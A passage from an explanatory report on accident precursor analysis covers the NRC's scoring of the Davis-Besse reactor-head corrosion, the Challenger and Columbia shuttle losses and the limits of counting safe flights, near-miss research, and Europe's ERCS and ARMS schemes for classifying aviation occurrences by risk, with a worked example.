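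Letting the size of the cavity vary raised the estimated chance of a rupture during the year a thousandfold. Oak Ridge estimated that the cavity as found would have failed at between 2,700 and 3,300 pounds per square inch, while the reactor normally ran at 2,185. If the analysts had held the cavity at its actual size, the chance of a rupture during the year would have been about 2×10^-4. Even if every such rupture had been a large one, the cavity would have added only about 3×10^-5 to the score.

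Either figure is defensible. The lower one measures the danger from the cavity as the engineers found it, while the higher one accounts for the luck in how fast it grew before anyone looked. The higher figure seems more useful for judging the plant's safety, because nobody was watching the cavity or controlling its growth, but it depends much more on the experts' judgment.

### Combining the three faults

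The NRC assumed that the damaged head, the vulnerable sump and the defective pumps had existed together for a year. After a break, the emergency systems first inject water from a tank. When the tank runs low, they must reuse the water that has collected in the sump, so a blocked sump can lead to core damage.

For the sump, the analysts started from a study of 69 plants in which experts had turned verbal judgements into probabilities, such as 0.6 for "likely" and 0.4 for "possible". The uncertainties were too large to support a direct calculation for any one plant, so the analysts compared Davis-Besse with the others and chose a range. For a large break in the head, the range was 0.1 to 0.4, and they used its geometric mean, the square root of 0.1 × 0.4, which is 0.2.

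Tests had shown that debris would quickly damage the injection pumps, so the analysts assumed the pumps would certainly fail if they had to draw water from the sump after a small or medium break. The main paths to core damage were as follows.

| Path | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Large break, sump blocks, pumps cannot keep working | 0.026 × 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.0042 |
| Medium break, injection pumps fail, crew does not cool the plant fast enough | 0.015 × 1 × 0.06 | 0.0009 |
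| Medium break, sump blocks, pumps cannot keep working | 0.015 × 0.03 × 0.5 | 0.0002 |
| Small break, injection pumps fail, crew does not cool the plant | 0.17 × 1 × 0.001 | 0.0002 |

The ΔCDP was 6×10^-3 with the smaller paths included and the plant's normal risk subtracted, which made Davis-Besse a significant precursor. It was still the most recent one listed in the NRC's 2024 programme description. The list also includes a 1985 loss of feedwater at the same plant, with a score of 10^-2.

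The analysts did not produce a full probability range for the result. Instead, they changed one group of assumptions at a time.

| Assumption changed | Resulting ΔCDP |
|---|---|
| Likelihood and size of breaks | 3×10^-3 to 3×10^-2 |
| Sump as reliable as older models assumed | 2×10^-3 |
| Highest plausible chance of a blocked sump | 1×10^-2 |
| Injection pumps in normal order | 5×10^-3 |

All of these results are above 10^-3, so the event's category does not depend on any one of these assumptions. The exact score is much less certain. The NRC acknowledged that different experts, or different questions to the same experts, might have produced different results, but did not test this.

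The loose labels at Palisades had posed a similar problem in 1994, but that event was not scored. The Davis-Besse analysts could draw on the study of 69 plants, and their event was far more alarming, which justified the work.

### What the narrow calculation missed

The NRC's comparison cases make it possible to see how much each omission mattered.

| What the calculation includes | ΔCDP for one year |
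|---|---|
| Nozzle ejection only | 5×10^-5 |
| Damaged head, with sump and pumps in normal order | 6×10^-4 |
| Damaged head, vulnerable sump and defective pumps | 6×10^-3 |

Including the corrosion raises the estimate about twelvefold, and including the other two faults raises it another tenfold. If the full risk is spread evenly over the year, six weeks account for about 7×10^-4, more than 100 times the nozzle-only figure. The last six weeks were probably riskier than average, because the cavity was growing.

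A more careful calculation of nozzle ejection would not have closed this gap. The NRC's later range for the six weeks, 2×10^-6 to 8×10^-6, covers only uncertainty about how nozzles break, and the greater danger came from the steel around them. An uncertainty range is misleading if the model omits the main mechanism, and readers are likely to trust a narrow range like this one more than a wide one.

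Nobody in 2001 could have known the size of the cavity, and FirstEnergy identified the sump and pump problems only after the shutdown. But two operators had already found significant corrosion on their vessel heads in 1987. The NRC could have listed such corrosion as a possible consequence of the suspected leaks, even without being able to calculate it, and this would have strengthened the case for inspecting by the end of the year.

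Inspectors had rated the head Red, the sump Yellow and the pumps White, treating each as a separate finding. The analysts' best estimates, assuming the rest of the plant was in normal order, were about 1×10^-6 for the sump and 3×10^-6 for the pumps. Adding these to the figure for the head barely changes it. But the three faults together posed ten times the risk given by this sum, because the damaged head made it much more likely that the plant would need its sump and pumps.

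### Three years to a final score

*Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* (Reyes, 2004) gives the programme's goal as 4 to 12 months per analysis, with more time for complex events that needed new methods. The Davis-Besse analysis took about three years.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 2002 | Plant shuts down and FirstEnergy reports cracked nozzles |
| May 2003 | NRC issues its final Red finding for the head |
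| March 2004 | NRC approves the restart |
| September 2004 | NRC sends the preliminary precursor analysis for review |
| January 2005 | Date of the final analysis |
| March 2005 | NRC issues the final analysis |

The score therefore came too late for both the shutdown decision and the restart. Faster work might have helped with the restart, but it could not have helped the NRC decide in 2001 whether to require an inspection. The analysis depended on the discovery of the cavity, laboratory tests of the damaged metal and tests of the pumps, all of which came after the shutdown.

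Although it came late, the score gave Congress and the public a measure of how serious the event was, and it showed how the three faults had worked together. In 2004 the NRC began work on a simpler procedure for using expert judgement where data are scarce, and a year later it was testing the procedure in the field (Reyes, 2005, *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*).

The NRC had not finished scoring cracked nozzles at other plants either. In *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Results, Trends, and Insights*, Hunter and Marksberry (2004) counted 37 actual or expected precursors for fiscal years 2001 and 2002. Ten of them were cases of nozzle cracking without a final score. Early calculations suggested that each would exceed 10^-6 but not reach 10^-3, so the NRC included them in the total. It left them out of the separate trends for different levels of severity because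 it did not know which level they belonged to.

In that report, precursors between 10^-5 and 10^-4 showed a statistically significant decline up to 2002. A year later, the NRC provisionally placed the nozzle cases in this group, and Reyes reported no trend for it. The later test also covered two more years, so the nozzle cases may not explain the whole change. But the earlier test had left out ten events that the NRC already expected to count as precursors, and a reader who looked only at the group's trend would not have known about them.

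## The space shuttle: recurring damage accepted as normal

NASA engineers could inspect much of the space shuttle's damage after each landing, whereas the NRC had to judge damage at Davis-Besse that nobody had seen. Twice, one kind of damage kept recurring until it destroyed a shuttle. Hot gas burned rubber seals in the booster rockets for years before the loss of Challenger in January 1986. Foam insulation broke off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle on most flights before the loss of Columbia in February 2003. Both accidents killed all seven people on board. In each case, NASA had kept clearing flights without a usable probability that the next occurrence would be fatal.

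### Burned seals in the booster rockets

Each shuttle took off with two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments. Two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealed each joint between segments (a field joint), with putty in front to keep hot gas away from them. The nozzle joint also had two rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings.

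The second ring was a backup for the first. But in a 1977 pressure test, the metal parts of the joint bent apart instead of together, which could leave the second ring too loose to seal. Engineers at Marshall, the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, asked for a redesign but did not get one. In 1980, NASA classified the joint as 1R, the category for systems that had a backup but whose complete failure could destroy the shuttle. After more tests, Marshall removed the R in December 1982 because it could no longer count on the second ring. NASA's rules required a backup for a joint like this, so headquarters approved a waiver in March 1983, about a week before the next launch. Several managers later said they had still expected the second ring to work in all but the worst cases.

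Fourteen of the 24 shuttle flights before Challenger's last one had erosion, heat damage or escaped gas at one or more booster seals. Only two of these were among the first nine flights, and the other twelve were among the next fifteen. The table lists the main cases. NASA's flight codes do not always follow launch order.

| Flight | What inspectors found | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | First ring in a field joint eroded by 0.053 inches (1.3 mm) | Did not discuss it at the review before the next flight |
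| STS-6, April 1983 | Signs of heat on the first ring in both nozzle joints | Did not mention it at the next review |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Opened a problem report, but set no limit on launches |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Damage in four joints, with heat reaching a second ring for the first time | Called it an acceptable risk |
| 51-B, April 1985 | First ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and lost 0.171 inches (4.3 mm); second ring also eroded | Imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for every flight |
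| 61-A, October 1985 | Nozzle erosion, and gas past the first ring in two field joints | Did not mention it at the top-level review before the next flight |

Part of the increase probably came from a safety check in which workers pumped air between the two rings before launch to look for leaks. The air could blow holes in the putty, and during ignition hot gas shot through these holes onto the first ring. As Thiokol raised the test pressure on the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with nozzle-ring damage rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. The engineers knew about this connection but kept the higher pressure because, at lower pressure, the putty alone could hold the air and hide a ring that was not sealing.

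### A margin of five thousandths of an inch

After 41-B, Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches (2.3 mm). In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches (2.4 mm) cut away still sealed at pressures well above the motor's. NASA cleared the next flight on the basis of this margin of about 5%. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, later pointed to tests in which a ring had sealed after losing 0.125 inches (3.2 mm), more than twice the worst erosion seen in a field joint. But the 1984 reviews had relied on the smaller margin.

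The calculation was a bounding analysis, but it left out the more dangerous mechanism. It assumed that the ring sealed before the gas cut into it. If the ring did not seal, gas flowed around it and removed much more rubber. This happened on 51-B, where the erosion was nearly twice the calculated maximum. By then, Thiokol had lowered its prediction to 0.070 inches (1.8 mm).

Marshall recognised that this was something new. In July 1985 it imposed a launch constraint, which required the project to resolve the problem or justify flying with it. Mulloy waived the constraint for each of the next six flights. He blamed the damage to 51-B's nozzle joint on a weak leak test, and tests for later flights used the higher pressure. The constraint did not cover the field joints. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, put it to him that if the erosion analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the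 similar analysis for the field joint was also suspect. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had made much the same point in a memo on 31 July 1985. He wrote that if the first ring failed to seal in a field joint, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held.

Warnings also lost detail as they moved up through management. After 51-C, Thiokol prepared an 18-page analysis that named low temperature as a concern. By the headquarters review, it had become a single chart that did not mention temperature. The top two levels of shuttle management apparently never heard about the launch constraint. In December 1985, Marshall wanted old problems off the list, so Thiokol asked to close the O-ring problem even though its engineers were still looking for a fix. Mulloy said he rejected the request, but staff mistakenly recorded the problem as closed on 23 January 1986. The review for Challenger's launch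 five days later therefore did not show an open constraint.

### The flights left out of the comparison

On the night before the launch, with cold weather forecast, managers compared the temperatures of only the flights that had suffered damage. They saw no pattern, because damage had occurred at both 53°F (12°C) and 75°F (24°C). When the Presidential Commission included the flights without damage, it found that damage had occurred on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F (19°C) or above.

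Those counts match the damage to field joints. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. Thiokol's own tests provided a possible explanation. They measured whether a compressed ring would spring back fast enough to stay in contact with the metal as the joint opened. The ring kept contact at 100°F (38°C), lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F (24°C), and had not regained it after ten minutes at 50°F (10°C). The joints on Challenger were colder still, at 31°F (−1°C).

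These data showed that a launch at 31°F was far outside NASA's experience, in the direction that made damage more likely, though nobody could have turned them into a reliable probability of losing the shuttle. Thiokol at first advised in writing against launching below 53°F. Its management reversed the advice while its engineers continued to object. According to the Presidential Commission, the officials who made the final decision did not know about the original advice or the recent O-ring problems. A joint in the right-hand booster failed, and the shuttle was lost.

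### Foam strikes before Columbia

The shuttle's external fuel tank had a coat of foam to keep its very cold contents from boiling and to stop ice forming on the outside. The design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris that could endanger the crew, so the designers gave the shuttle's heat shield almost no resistance to impact. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) documents that the first flight, in 1981, broke these rules, and that debris damaged so many heat-shield tiles that NASA had to replace more than 300. Photographs showed foam loss on 65 of the 79 flights with available images, and shuttles returned with an average of 143 dents in their tiles.

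Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a block of foam shaped by hand near where the front of the shuttle was attached to the tank. Foam is known to have broken off this ramp seven times.

| Flight | Foam lost from the left ramp | How NASA classified it |
|---|---|---|
| STS-7, June 1983 | 19 by 12 inches (48 by 30 cm) | In-flight anomaly, closed after repairs to the tiles |
| STS-32R, January 1990 | Edge of a hole up to 28 inches (71 cm) wide | In-flight anomaly, closed with trapped gas as the likely cause |
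| STS-50, June 1992 | 26 by 10 inches (66 by 25 cm) | "Accepted flight risk" to one office, not a safety issue to another |
| STS-52, October 1992 | 8 by 4 inches (20 by 10 cm) | None, because nobody noticed |
| STS-62, March 1994 | 3 by 1 inches (8 by 3 cm) | None, because nobody noticed |
| STS-112, October 2002 | 12 by 5 by 4 inches (30 by 13 by 10 cm) | An "action" to find the cause, with no need to finish before the next flight |
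| STS-107, January 2003 | About 1,200 cubic inches (20 litres) | In-flight anomaly |

The "in-flight anomaly" label mattered because NASA had to resolve any such anomaly before the next launch, or prove that it did not threaten the shuttle or crew. After STS-7, NASA met this requirement by repairing the damaged tiles, without correcting the cause of the foam loss. From 1992 it sometimes launched with a foam anomaly unresolved. The foam loss on STS-112 was the first known loss from the ramp to which NASA assigned only an "action", and NASA postponed the due date until after Columbia's planned return.

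NASA also sorted problems by whether they were "in family", meaning that engineers had seen, analysed and understood them before. An "accepted risk" was a known threat that NASA could not completely eliminate, but whose causes were unlikely to recur. Foam loss fitted neither definition well. It recurred on most flights, and Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings* includes the board's conclusion that NASA did not fully understand why the foam came off. Staff had seen the problem so often that they treated it as understood. The board called this "normalization of deviance", a term from the sociologist Diane Vaughan.

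In December 1988, Atlantis's STS-27R flight had shown how bad debris damage could be. Material from a booster's nose cap hit the shuttle, made 707 dents and knocked off a tile. By luck, a thick aluminium plate lay under the missing tile, and the commander believed that hot gas might otherwise have burned through. NASA had asked the crew to inspect the damage in orbit with a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm. Afterwards it changed the nose-cap material and closed the case, which dealt with one source of debris but left the tiles as fragile as before.

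### The case for flying after STS-112

On 31 October 2002, NASA reviewed whether the next shuttle, STS-113, could fly despite the foam lost on STS-112. The tank project's manager argued that foam had not caused dangerous damage in 112 flights, including three with known losses from the ramp. He also said, incorrectly, that the ramp's design had not changed. NASA wanted to fly soon because the crew on the space station was nearing its 180-day limit and station assembly had a fixed target date.

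NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that the ramp area would not shed foam on the next flight, based on 61 earlier flights. Those flights all came after the foam loss on STS-50, so the estimate left out three losses that NASA knew about. The office also treated the left and right ramps as equally likely to shed foam, although nobody had seen a loss from the right one. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted seven losses among the 72 flights with good enough images of the left ramp. That is a rate of about 10%, ten times the 1% implied by the office's estimate.

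Even a correct figure would have covered only the first step towards an accident. NASA also needed the probability that the foam would hit a vulnerable part of the shuttle and break it. In 1990, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback calculated something close to this for the tiles. They estimated that tile failure would destroy a shuttle about once in 1,000 flights and attributed 40% of this risk to debris, or about 1 in 2,500 flights. NASA praised the study but, according to the board, did not make full use of it. Even if it had, the result might have reassured managers too much, because it covered only tiles and the fatal hole in Columbia was in a carbon panel on the front edge of the wing. The Davis-Besse calculation had a similar gap because it covered only nozzles.

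### Columbia's last flight

On 16 January 2003, foam from the left ramp hit Columbia's left wing about 82 seconds after liftoff. Engineers saw it on film the next day and spent the weekend estimating the damage with a formula called Crater, which predicts how deeply debris will penetrate a tile. The predicted depth was greater than the tile's thickness. They discounted this because Crater had exaggerated the damage in earlier tests and did not allow for the tile's dense lower layer. But those tests had used pieces of up to 3 cubic inches (49 cm³), and the foam that hit Columbia was about 400 times larger, so nobody knew whether Crater would still overestimate the damage.

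For the carbon panels, the engineers used a similar formula based on tests with ice. It predicted that debris would penetrate a panel if it hit at more than 15 degrees, and in one of their reconstructed paths the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees. They judged that foam would not get through because it was lighter than ice. Some of them were uncomfortable with this judgement, but they did not analyse the panels further.

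When a pessimistic calculation cannot show that an event is safe, the next step should be to look for better information. The engineers wanted photographs of the wing in orbit, and NASA staff requested them three times, but managers decided not to obtain any. Photographs would have cost far less than the inspection that the NRC wanted at Davis-Besse, which required a shutdown. On 21 January, Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, said that NASA could not do much about the damage during the flight. She was more concerned with whether the foam problem would delay the next launch, and wrote the same day that the rationale for flying after STS-112 "was lousy then and still is". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board disagreed that little could be done, and described a rescue or repair that might have saved the crew.

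### How little a run of safe flights proves

The argument from 112 flights sounds strong, but a short calculation shows its limits. If each flight has the same chance p of ending in a loss, and the flights are independent, the chance of n safe flights in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so pn is about 3 and the limit is about 3/n. The approximation is poor for small n, so the table also gives the exact value.

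| Record | Flights without a loss from this cause | 3/n | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flights before Challenger's last | 24 | 12.5% | 11.7% |
| Flights with damaged field-joint rings | 7 | 43% | 35% |
| Flights cited in the STS-113 review | 112 | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| Known ramp losses cited in that review | 3 | 100% | 63% |

The 112 flights were therefore consistent with losing a shuttle to foam once in about 38 flights. NASA would have needed about 3,000 safe flights to show with the same confidence that the risk was below 1 in 1,000.

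The last row is more relevant to a flight on which the ramp has already shed foam. Surviving three times can't rule out a 63% chance of disaster each time. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the Rogers Commission, compared the decisions about O-rings to Russian roulette. With one bullet in six chambers and a fresh spin each time, a player has a 58% chance of surviving three turns, and surviving them does not make the fourth any safer.

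The real risk could have been much lower than these limits. Seven safe flights with damaged field joints make it unlikely that such damage usually destroyed the shuttle. But safe flights are weak evidence about the range of risk that matters in deciding whether to fly. A shuttle with a 1% chance of loss per flight would complete 24 flights safely 79% of the time, and one with a 0.1% chance would do so 98% of the time, so 24 safe flights barely help to distinguish between them.

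The formula also assumes that conditions stay the same. Before Challenger, no shuttle had launched with its joints below 53°F, so there were no safe flights to count at 31°F, and the formula gives no upper limit on the risk at that temperature. The damage was better evidence than the safe flights, because the designers had not expected any damage.

### Experiments on near misses

People may also feel safer after a lucky escape even if the risk has not changed. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) studied this with experiments in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*. They defined a near miss as an event in which chance helped avert failure, and distinguished the risk people feel from the risk that can be calculated. They expected organisations to learn little from near misses because managers count them as successes and then feel safer.

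In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley showed participants data about failures. Only one of the two groups also read a final paragraph about near misses, so any difference between the groups' choices would come from that paragraph, as long as the groups were otherwise alike.

In a later paper, *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) examined when near misses lead to complacency and when they lead to action. They narrowed the term to good outcomes that depended on chance, and their scenarios included a hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a dangerous storm. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes their main result, that people who interpreted a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger of later hazards and made riskier decisions.

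The experiments fit part of the shuttle's history. After 51-B, Mulloy and Boisjoly had the same facts, but Mulloy could point out that the second ring had held, while Boisjoly saw that it might not hold in another joint. The STS-113 review likewise counted three flights with ramp losses as having gone well.

The experiments support only limited conclusions about NASA. A written scenario can't reproduce years of work on one machine, with a launch schedule and colleagues who object. A safe outcome can also justify a slightly lower estimate of risk, so an experiment has to separate this from false comfort. And complacency can't explain every decision at NASA. The officials who approved Challenger's launch did not know about recent O-ring damage, so it could not have reassured them.

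### NASA's handbook for precursors

NASA published its *Accident Precursor Analysis Handbook* in December 2011, a few months after the last shuttle flight. *An Accident Precursor Analysis Process Tailored for NASA Space Systems*, by Groen, Stamatelatos and colleagues, describes the process as a bridge between risk models and anomalies. The models often rely on historical or generic failure statistics, while anomalies show which failure mechanisms occur in a particular system.

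The process starts with anomalies as candidate precursors. Analysts consider what each anomaly implies for the safety of the system, then what it could lead to in other circumstances. An anomaly counts as a precursor if it points to more serious consequences unless someone takes effective corrective action, so analysts cannot dismiss it just because the system survived the original event. This test is broader than the reactor programme's first screening, which relies mostly on lists of known systems and complications.

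NASA combines calculation with structured deliberation among specialists. The handbook has a tool for grading anomalies by deliberation, a risk index for anomalous conditions and guidance on tracking trends. Deliberation is most useful when engineers do not understand a mechanism well enough to model it, because they can still grade the anomaly and keep working on it. Panels using the NRC's Appendix M do something similar for inspection findings.

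The process would probably have kept both shuttle problems open. For the ring that failed to seal on 51-B, the obvious projection was the same failure in a field joint on a cold day. On STS-112, foam left a dent 3 inches (8 cm) deep in a booster, and the obvious projection was foam of the same size hitting the wing. Neither problem had an effective fix, so neither would have met the condition for dropping it.

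Projection has a drawback, because almost any fault could be fatal in some imaginable circumstances. Flights averaged 143 dents each, so analysts would have had to decide which ones needed further analysis. Their grades would also have depended on who took part. A group that already regarded foam as a maintenance problem might have given it a low grade under any procedure, and a high grade would have changed little unless someone was willing to delay a launch. It is unclear whether any NASA programme has used the handbook to make that kind of decision.

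## European aviation: scoring every reported occurrence by judgement

NASA's handbook suits a modest number of anomalies that specialists can discuss at length. European aviation authorities receive reports on everything from airliners to balloons, and nobody could build a probabilistic risk assessment for each one. They rank the reports by judging how bad an accident could have been and how well the remaining barriers would have prevented it.

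The older labels, "accident" and "serious incident", depend largely on the outcome. If a passenger breaks a leg in turbulence, the flight counts as an accident, but if two full airliners miss each other by a few metres, the event is only a serious incident. Werfelman (2018), in *A New Way to Measure*, reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) believes such labels do not necessarily reflect the risk accurately.

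### The ARMS classification

An industry working group called Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) devised an earlier method, the Event Risk Classification. The analyst answers two questions. If the event had become an accident, what would the most credible outcome have been? How effective were the remaining barriers between the event and that outcome? The answers determine the event's box in a four-by-four matrix, and each box has an index value.

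| Most credible outcome | Barriers effective | Limited | Minimal | Not effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft lost, or three or more deaths | 50 | 102 | 502 | 2,500 |
| One or two deaths, several serious injuries or major damage | 10 | 21 | 101 | 500 |
| Minor injuries or damage | 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| No accident | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

"Not effective" means that only luck or exceptional skill prevented the accident. The bottom row has a single value because the state of the barriers hardly matters if no accident could have followed. Outside that row, each box has its own value, so the index also identifies the box.

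The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, teaches the method. ICAO (2021) stresses that the index describes the risk of one event, not the risk from all similar future events. The analyst therefore doesn't need to know how often such events happen or how many flights were exposed to them, figures that reactor analysts often lack. For the same reason, the index does not replace a full assessment of a recurring hazard.

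The values rise roughly exponentially, and ICAO notes that an organisation can choose its own range, so they are chosen weights rather than measured frequencies. Moving from "minimal" to "not effective" multiplies the index by about five, but does not mean accidents become five times more likely.

### What European law requires

Regulation 376/2014, the EU law on reporting aviation occurrences, requires every occurrence report to include a risk classification. It also set a target date for a common method, which the European Commission developed by May 2017 with help from member states and EASA. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020) made this method, the European Risk Classification Scheme (ERCS), part of EU law. The scheme must score the risk of an occurrence, not its actual outcome.

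National authorities and EASA have had to use the ERCS since 1 January 2023, under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/2082* (2021). They review the classification in each report, change it if necessary and endorse it. Airlines and other organisations can keep their own methods, because the duty applies only to the authorities. If a report has a score from the standard ARMS matrix, the authority can convert it with a fixed procedure.

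### How the European scheme works

The first part of an ERCS score is a letter for severity. The scorer decides what type of accident the occurrence could have become, such as a collision in the air or a fire, and how many people it could have killed. The number of people usually depends on the size of the aircraft. A large cargo aircraft is scored the same as a passenger aircraft of similar size, even if the cargo aircraft carries only two pilots. The type of accident can also limit the letter. For example, an aircraft that runs off a runway can score no higher than S, however many seats it has.

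The second part is a number from 0 to 9 for the remaining barriers. EASA's *The common European risk classification scheme* lists eight barriers in order and gives each a weight.

| Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1. Design and maintenance of aircraft, equipment and infrastructure | 5 |
| 2. Planning before the flight or other activity | 2 |
| 3. Regulations, procedures and processes | 3 |
| 4. Awareness of the situation, and action on it | 2 |
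| 5. Warning systems, and action on their alerts | 3 |
| 6. Late recovery | 1 |
| 7. Protections that limit the outcome, including "providence" | 1 |
| 8. Low energy, for minor types of accident only | 1 |

The scorer first identifies the barrier that stopped the event from becoming an accident. Earlier barriers don't count, because the event had already passed them. The scorer then judges whether each later barrier would have worked. The scorer adds the weight of the stopping barrier to the weights of the later barriers judged to have worked if needed, halves the total and rounds it up to a whole number. A high number means strong barriers were left, and 0 means the accident happened.

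The letter and number together make a score such as X1 or M4. Each score has a colour, which shows how urgently the authority should act, and a numerical value, which can be added up across occurrences.

| Severity | Possible deaths | Value at barrier score 1 | Red scores | Yellow scores | Green scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | More than 100 | 100,000 | 0–2 | 3–4 | 5–9 |
| S | 20–100 | 50,000 | 0–2 | 3–4 | 5–9 |
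| M | 2–19 | 10,000 | 0–1 | 2–3 | 4–9 |
| I | 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 1–2 | 3–9 |
| E | None, injuries only | 100 | None | 0–1 | 2–9 |

Each extra point on the barrier score divides the value by ten, so X2 is worth 10,000 and X3 is worth 1,000. A sixth letter, A, is for occurrences that could not have led to an accident and has a value of zero.

### Scoring a near-collision with the ground

On 23 May 2022, an Airbus A320 operated by Airhub Airlines approached Paris Charles de Gaulle airport in cloud. A controller gave the crew the wrong air pressure, 1011 hectopascals instead of 1001. Altimeters are set to this pressure, so the aircraft was about 280 feet (85 m) lower than its instruments showed. The crew could not see the runway at the height where they had to see it or give up the landing, so they began to climb. The aircraft came within 6 feet (2 m) of the ground while still 0.8 nautical miles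 (1.5 km) from the runway. Its ground-warning system gave no alert, but an alarm went off in the control tower and the controller called the crew. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, classified the event as a serious incident.

This score is an illustration, not an official one. The potential accident was a collision with terrain, and an A320 can carry more than 100 passengers, so the severity is X. A scorer could reason about the barriers as follows.

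| Barrier | Judgement | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | The event had passed them: the wrong pressure went unnoticed, and no warning prompted the climb | 0 |
| 6. Late recovery | Stopped the accident, because the crew climbed away just in time | 1 |
| 7. Protections | Assumed to have failed, since little would have protected an airliner that hit the ground there | 0 |
| 8. Low energy | Not applicable | 0 |

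The sum is 1, so the barrier score is 1 and the result is X1, a red score worth 100,000.

If another scorer thinks the controller's call prompted the climb, the stopping barrier is the warning system, worth 3 points. Late recovery comes after it and adds 1, because the scorer assumes it would still have worked. The sum is 4, which gives a barrier score of 2 and a result of X2. This is still red, but the different view of what stopped the accident has cut its value by a factor of ten, to 10,000.

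The effect of a further small change depends on the rest of the score. If the second scorer also credits protections with 1 point, the sum rises to 5 and the result becomes X3, a yellow score with a value of 1,000. If the first scorer does the same, the sum rises from 1 to 2 but the result is still X1, because sums of 1 and 2 give the same barrier score. The two scorers would then agree about protections, but their values for the event would differ by a factor of 100.

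The disagreement remains under the ARMS method. Someone who thought a trained manoeuvre had saved the aircraft would probably call the barriers "minimal" and get a score of 502, while someone who attributed the 6 feet to luck would choose "not effective" and get 2,500.

Either method would probably work for triage. Pelchen-Medwed (2023), in *European Risk Classification Sheme*, suggests that investigators look at red scores and those at the upper end of yellow so that they don't overlook serious incidents in which only one barrier may have remained, "sometimes luck". All three ERCS results for the Paris event would probably fall within that group. Investigators can use the authority's score or score the event themselves, and Pelchen-Medwed advises each country to agree in advance which score takes precedence.

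### Reports with too little information

The ERCS has no rating for a barrier whose state is unknown. Even with no information, the scorer must assume that the barrier either failed or remained, and EASA counts an assumed state the same as a known one. A wrong assumption about a warning system would change the sum by 3 points and the barrier score by one or two, which would change the event's value by a factor of 10 or 100.

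The rules do not tell scorers to assume the worst, so two authorities with the same report, if it had few details, could make different assumptions, one that a barrier failed and the other that it held. The final score does not show how much it depends on such assumptions. The NRC's 1994 appendix had the opposite weakness, because it explained what analysts did not know about each event but did not indicate the event's rank. An authority could avoid both weaknesses by publishing the number of assumed barriers next to each score.

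The European Commission also provides no direct conversion for reports that omit the type of occurrence or the aircraft's weight group. The authority then has to work out the severity from the ERCS rules.

Air traffic control uses another method, the Risk Analysis Tool, which grades events from A to E. Grade D means that investigators could not determine the severity. Only grades A, B, C and E convert directly to an ERCS score. The authority still has to classify a D event, so it can later give the event a score based on assumptions.

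### How well scorers agree

The Paris example shows that scorers can disagree, but not how often. In *Do experts agree when assessing risks?*, Karanikas and Kaspers studied this at a large European airline. They asked 10 accident investigators to judge the worst outcome, the most credible outcome and the level of risk for each of 12 real events. Agreement was low to moderate. In a separate study, they used software to weight the judgements of 14 experienced pilots and found that only four could reliably serve as experts.

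The distinction between the worst and the most credible outcome also matters for the ERCS, because the 2020 regulation uses both. Scorers must identify the "most likely type of accident" under its annex, but the "worst likely accident outcome" under Article 3. For an aircraft that slides off a wet runway, the most likely outcome might be damaged landing gear and the worst a fire that kills many passengers. Two careful scorers could therefore choose different severity letters if one considered the most likely outcome and the other the worst.

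The two studies involved only 24 people at one airline and do not show how consistently national authorities apply the ERCS. A fixed list of barriers might improve agreement by breaking one broad judgement into several narrower ones. But it also gives scorers more points to disagree on, and an early disagreement about which barrier prevented the accident changes which other barriers count.

A more recent paper shows how to measure agreement. Petuhovs (2025), in *Expert-Based Risk Assessment for Flight Safety Using Kendall's W and Pearson's Chi-Square*, uses a worked example to test whether experts rank hazards in a similar order. Kendall's W is 0 if their rankings have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. The chi-square test then shows whether the agreement is better than chance:

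chi-square = m(n − 1)W,

where m is the number of experts and n the number of items they rank.

This test is easy to pass. With 10 experts and 12 events, as in the airline study, a W of about 0.18 would be significant at the 0.05 level, although the experts would agree very little. W also measures agreement only on the order of the events. Two scorers could rank every event in the same order and get a W of 1 even if one scorer's values were all ten times higher. An authority that wants to add up scores also needs to check agreement on the values.

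### What happens when the scores are added up

The main benefit of the ERCS is that it leaves few events unranked. A report about a confusing procedure or a tired crew is scored on the same scale as a report about an engine fire. Green occurrences also stay in the data, and EASA wants analysts to use them to look for problems that could become more dangerous in combination. The cracked core shrouds of 1994, which were put in an appendix instead of being scored, would have received some score under a scheme like this.

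Authorities use the scores for more than triage. EASA (2024) ranks types of accident by adding up the numerical values of the occurrences in each, much as Norway's offshore regulator uses weighted indicators. The first ranking covered only 2023, and EASA planned to add a year at a time until the ranking covered five. ICAO considers the sum of individual event risks an adequate way to monitor safety performance.

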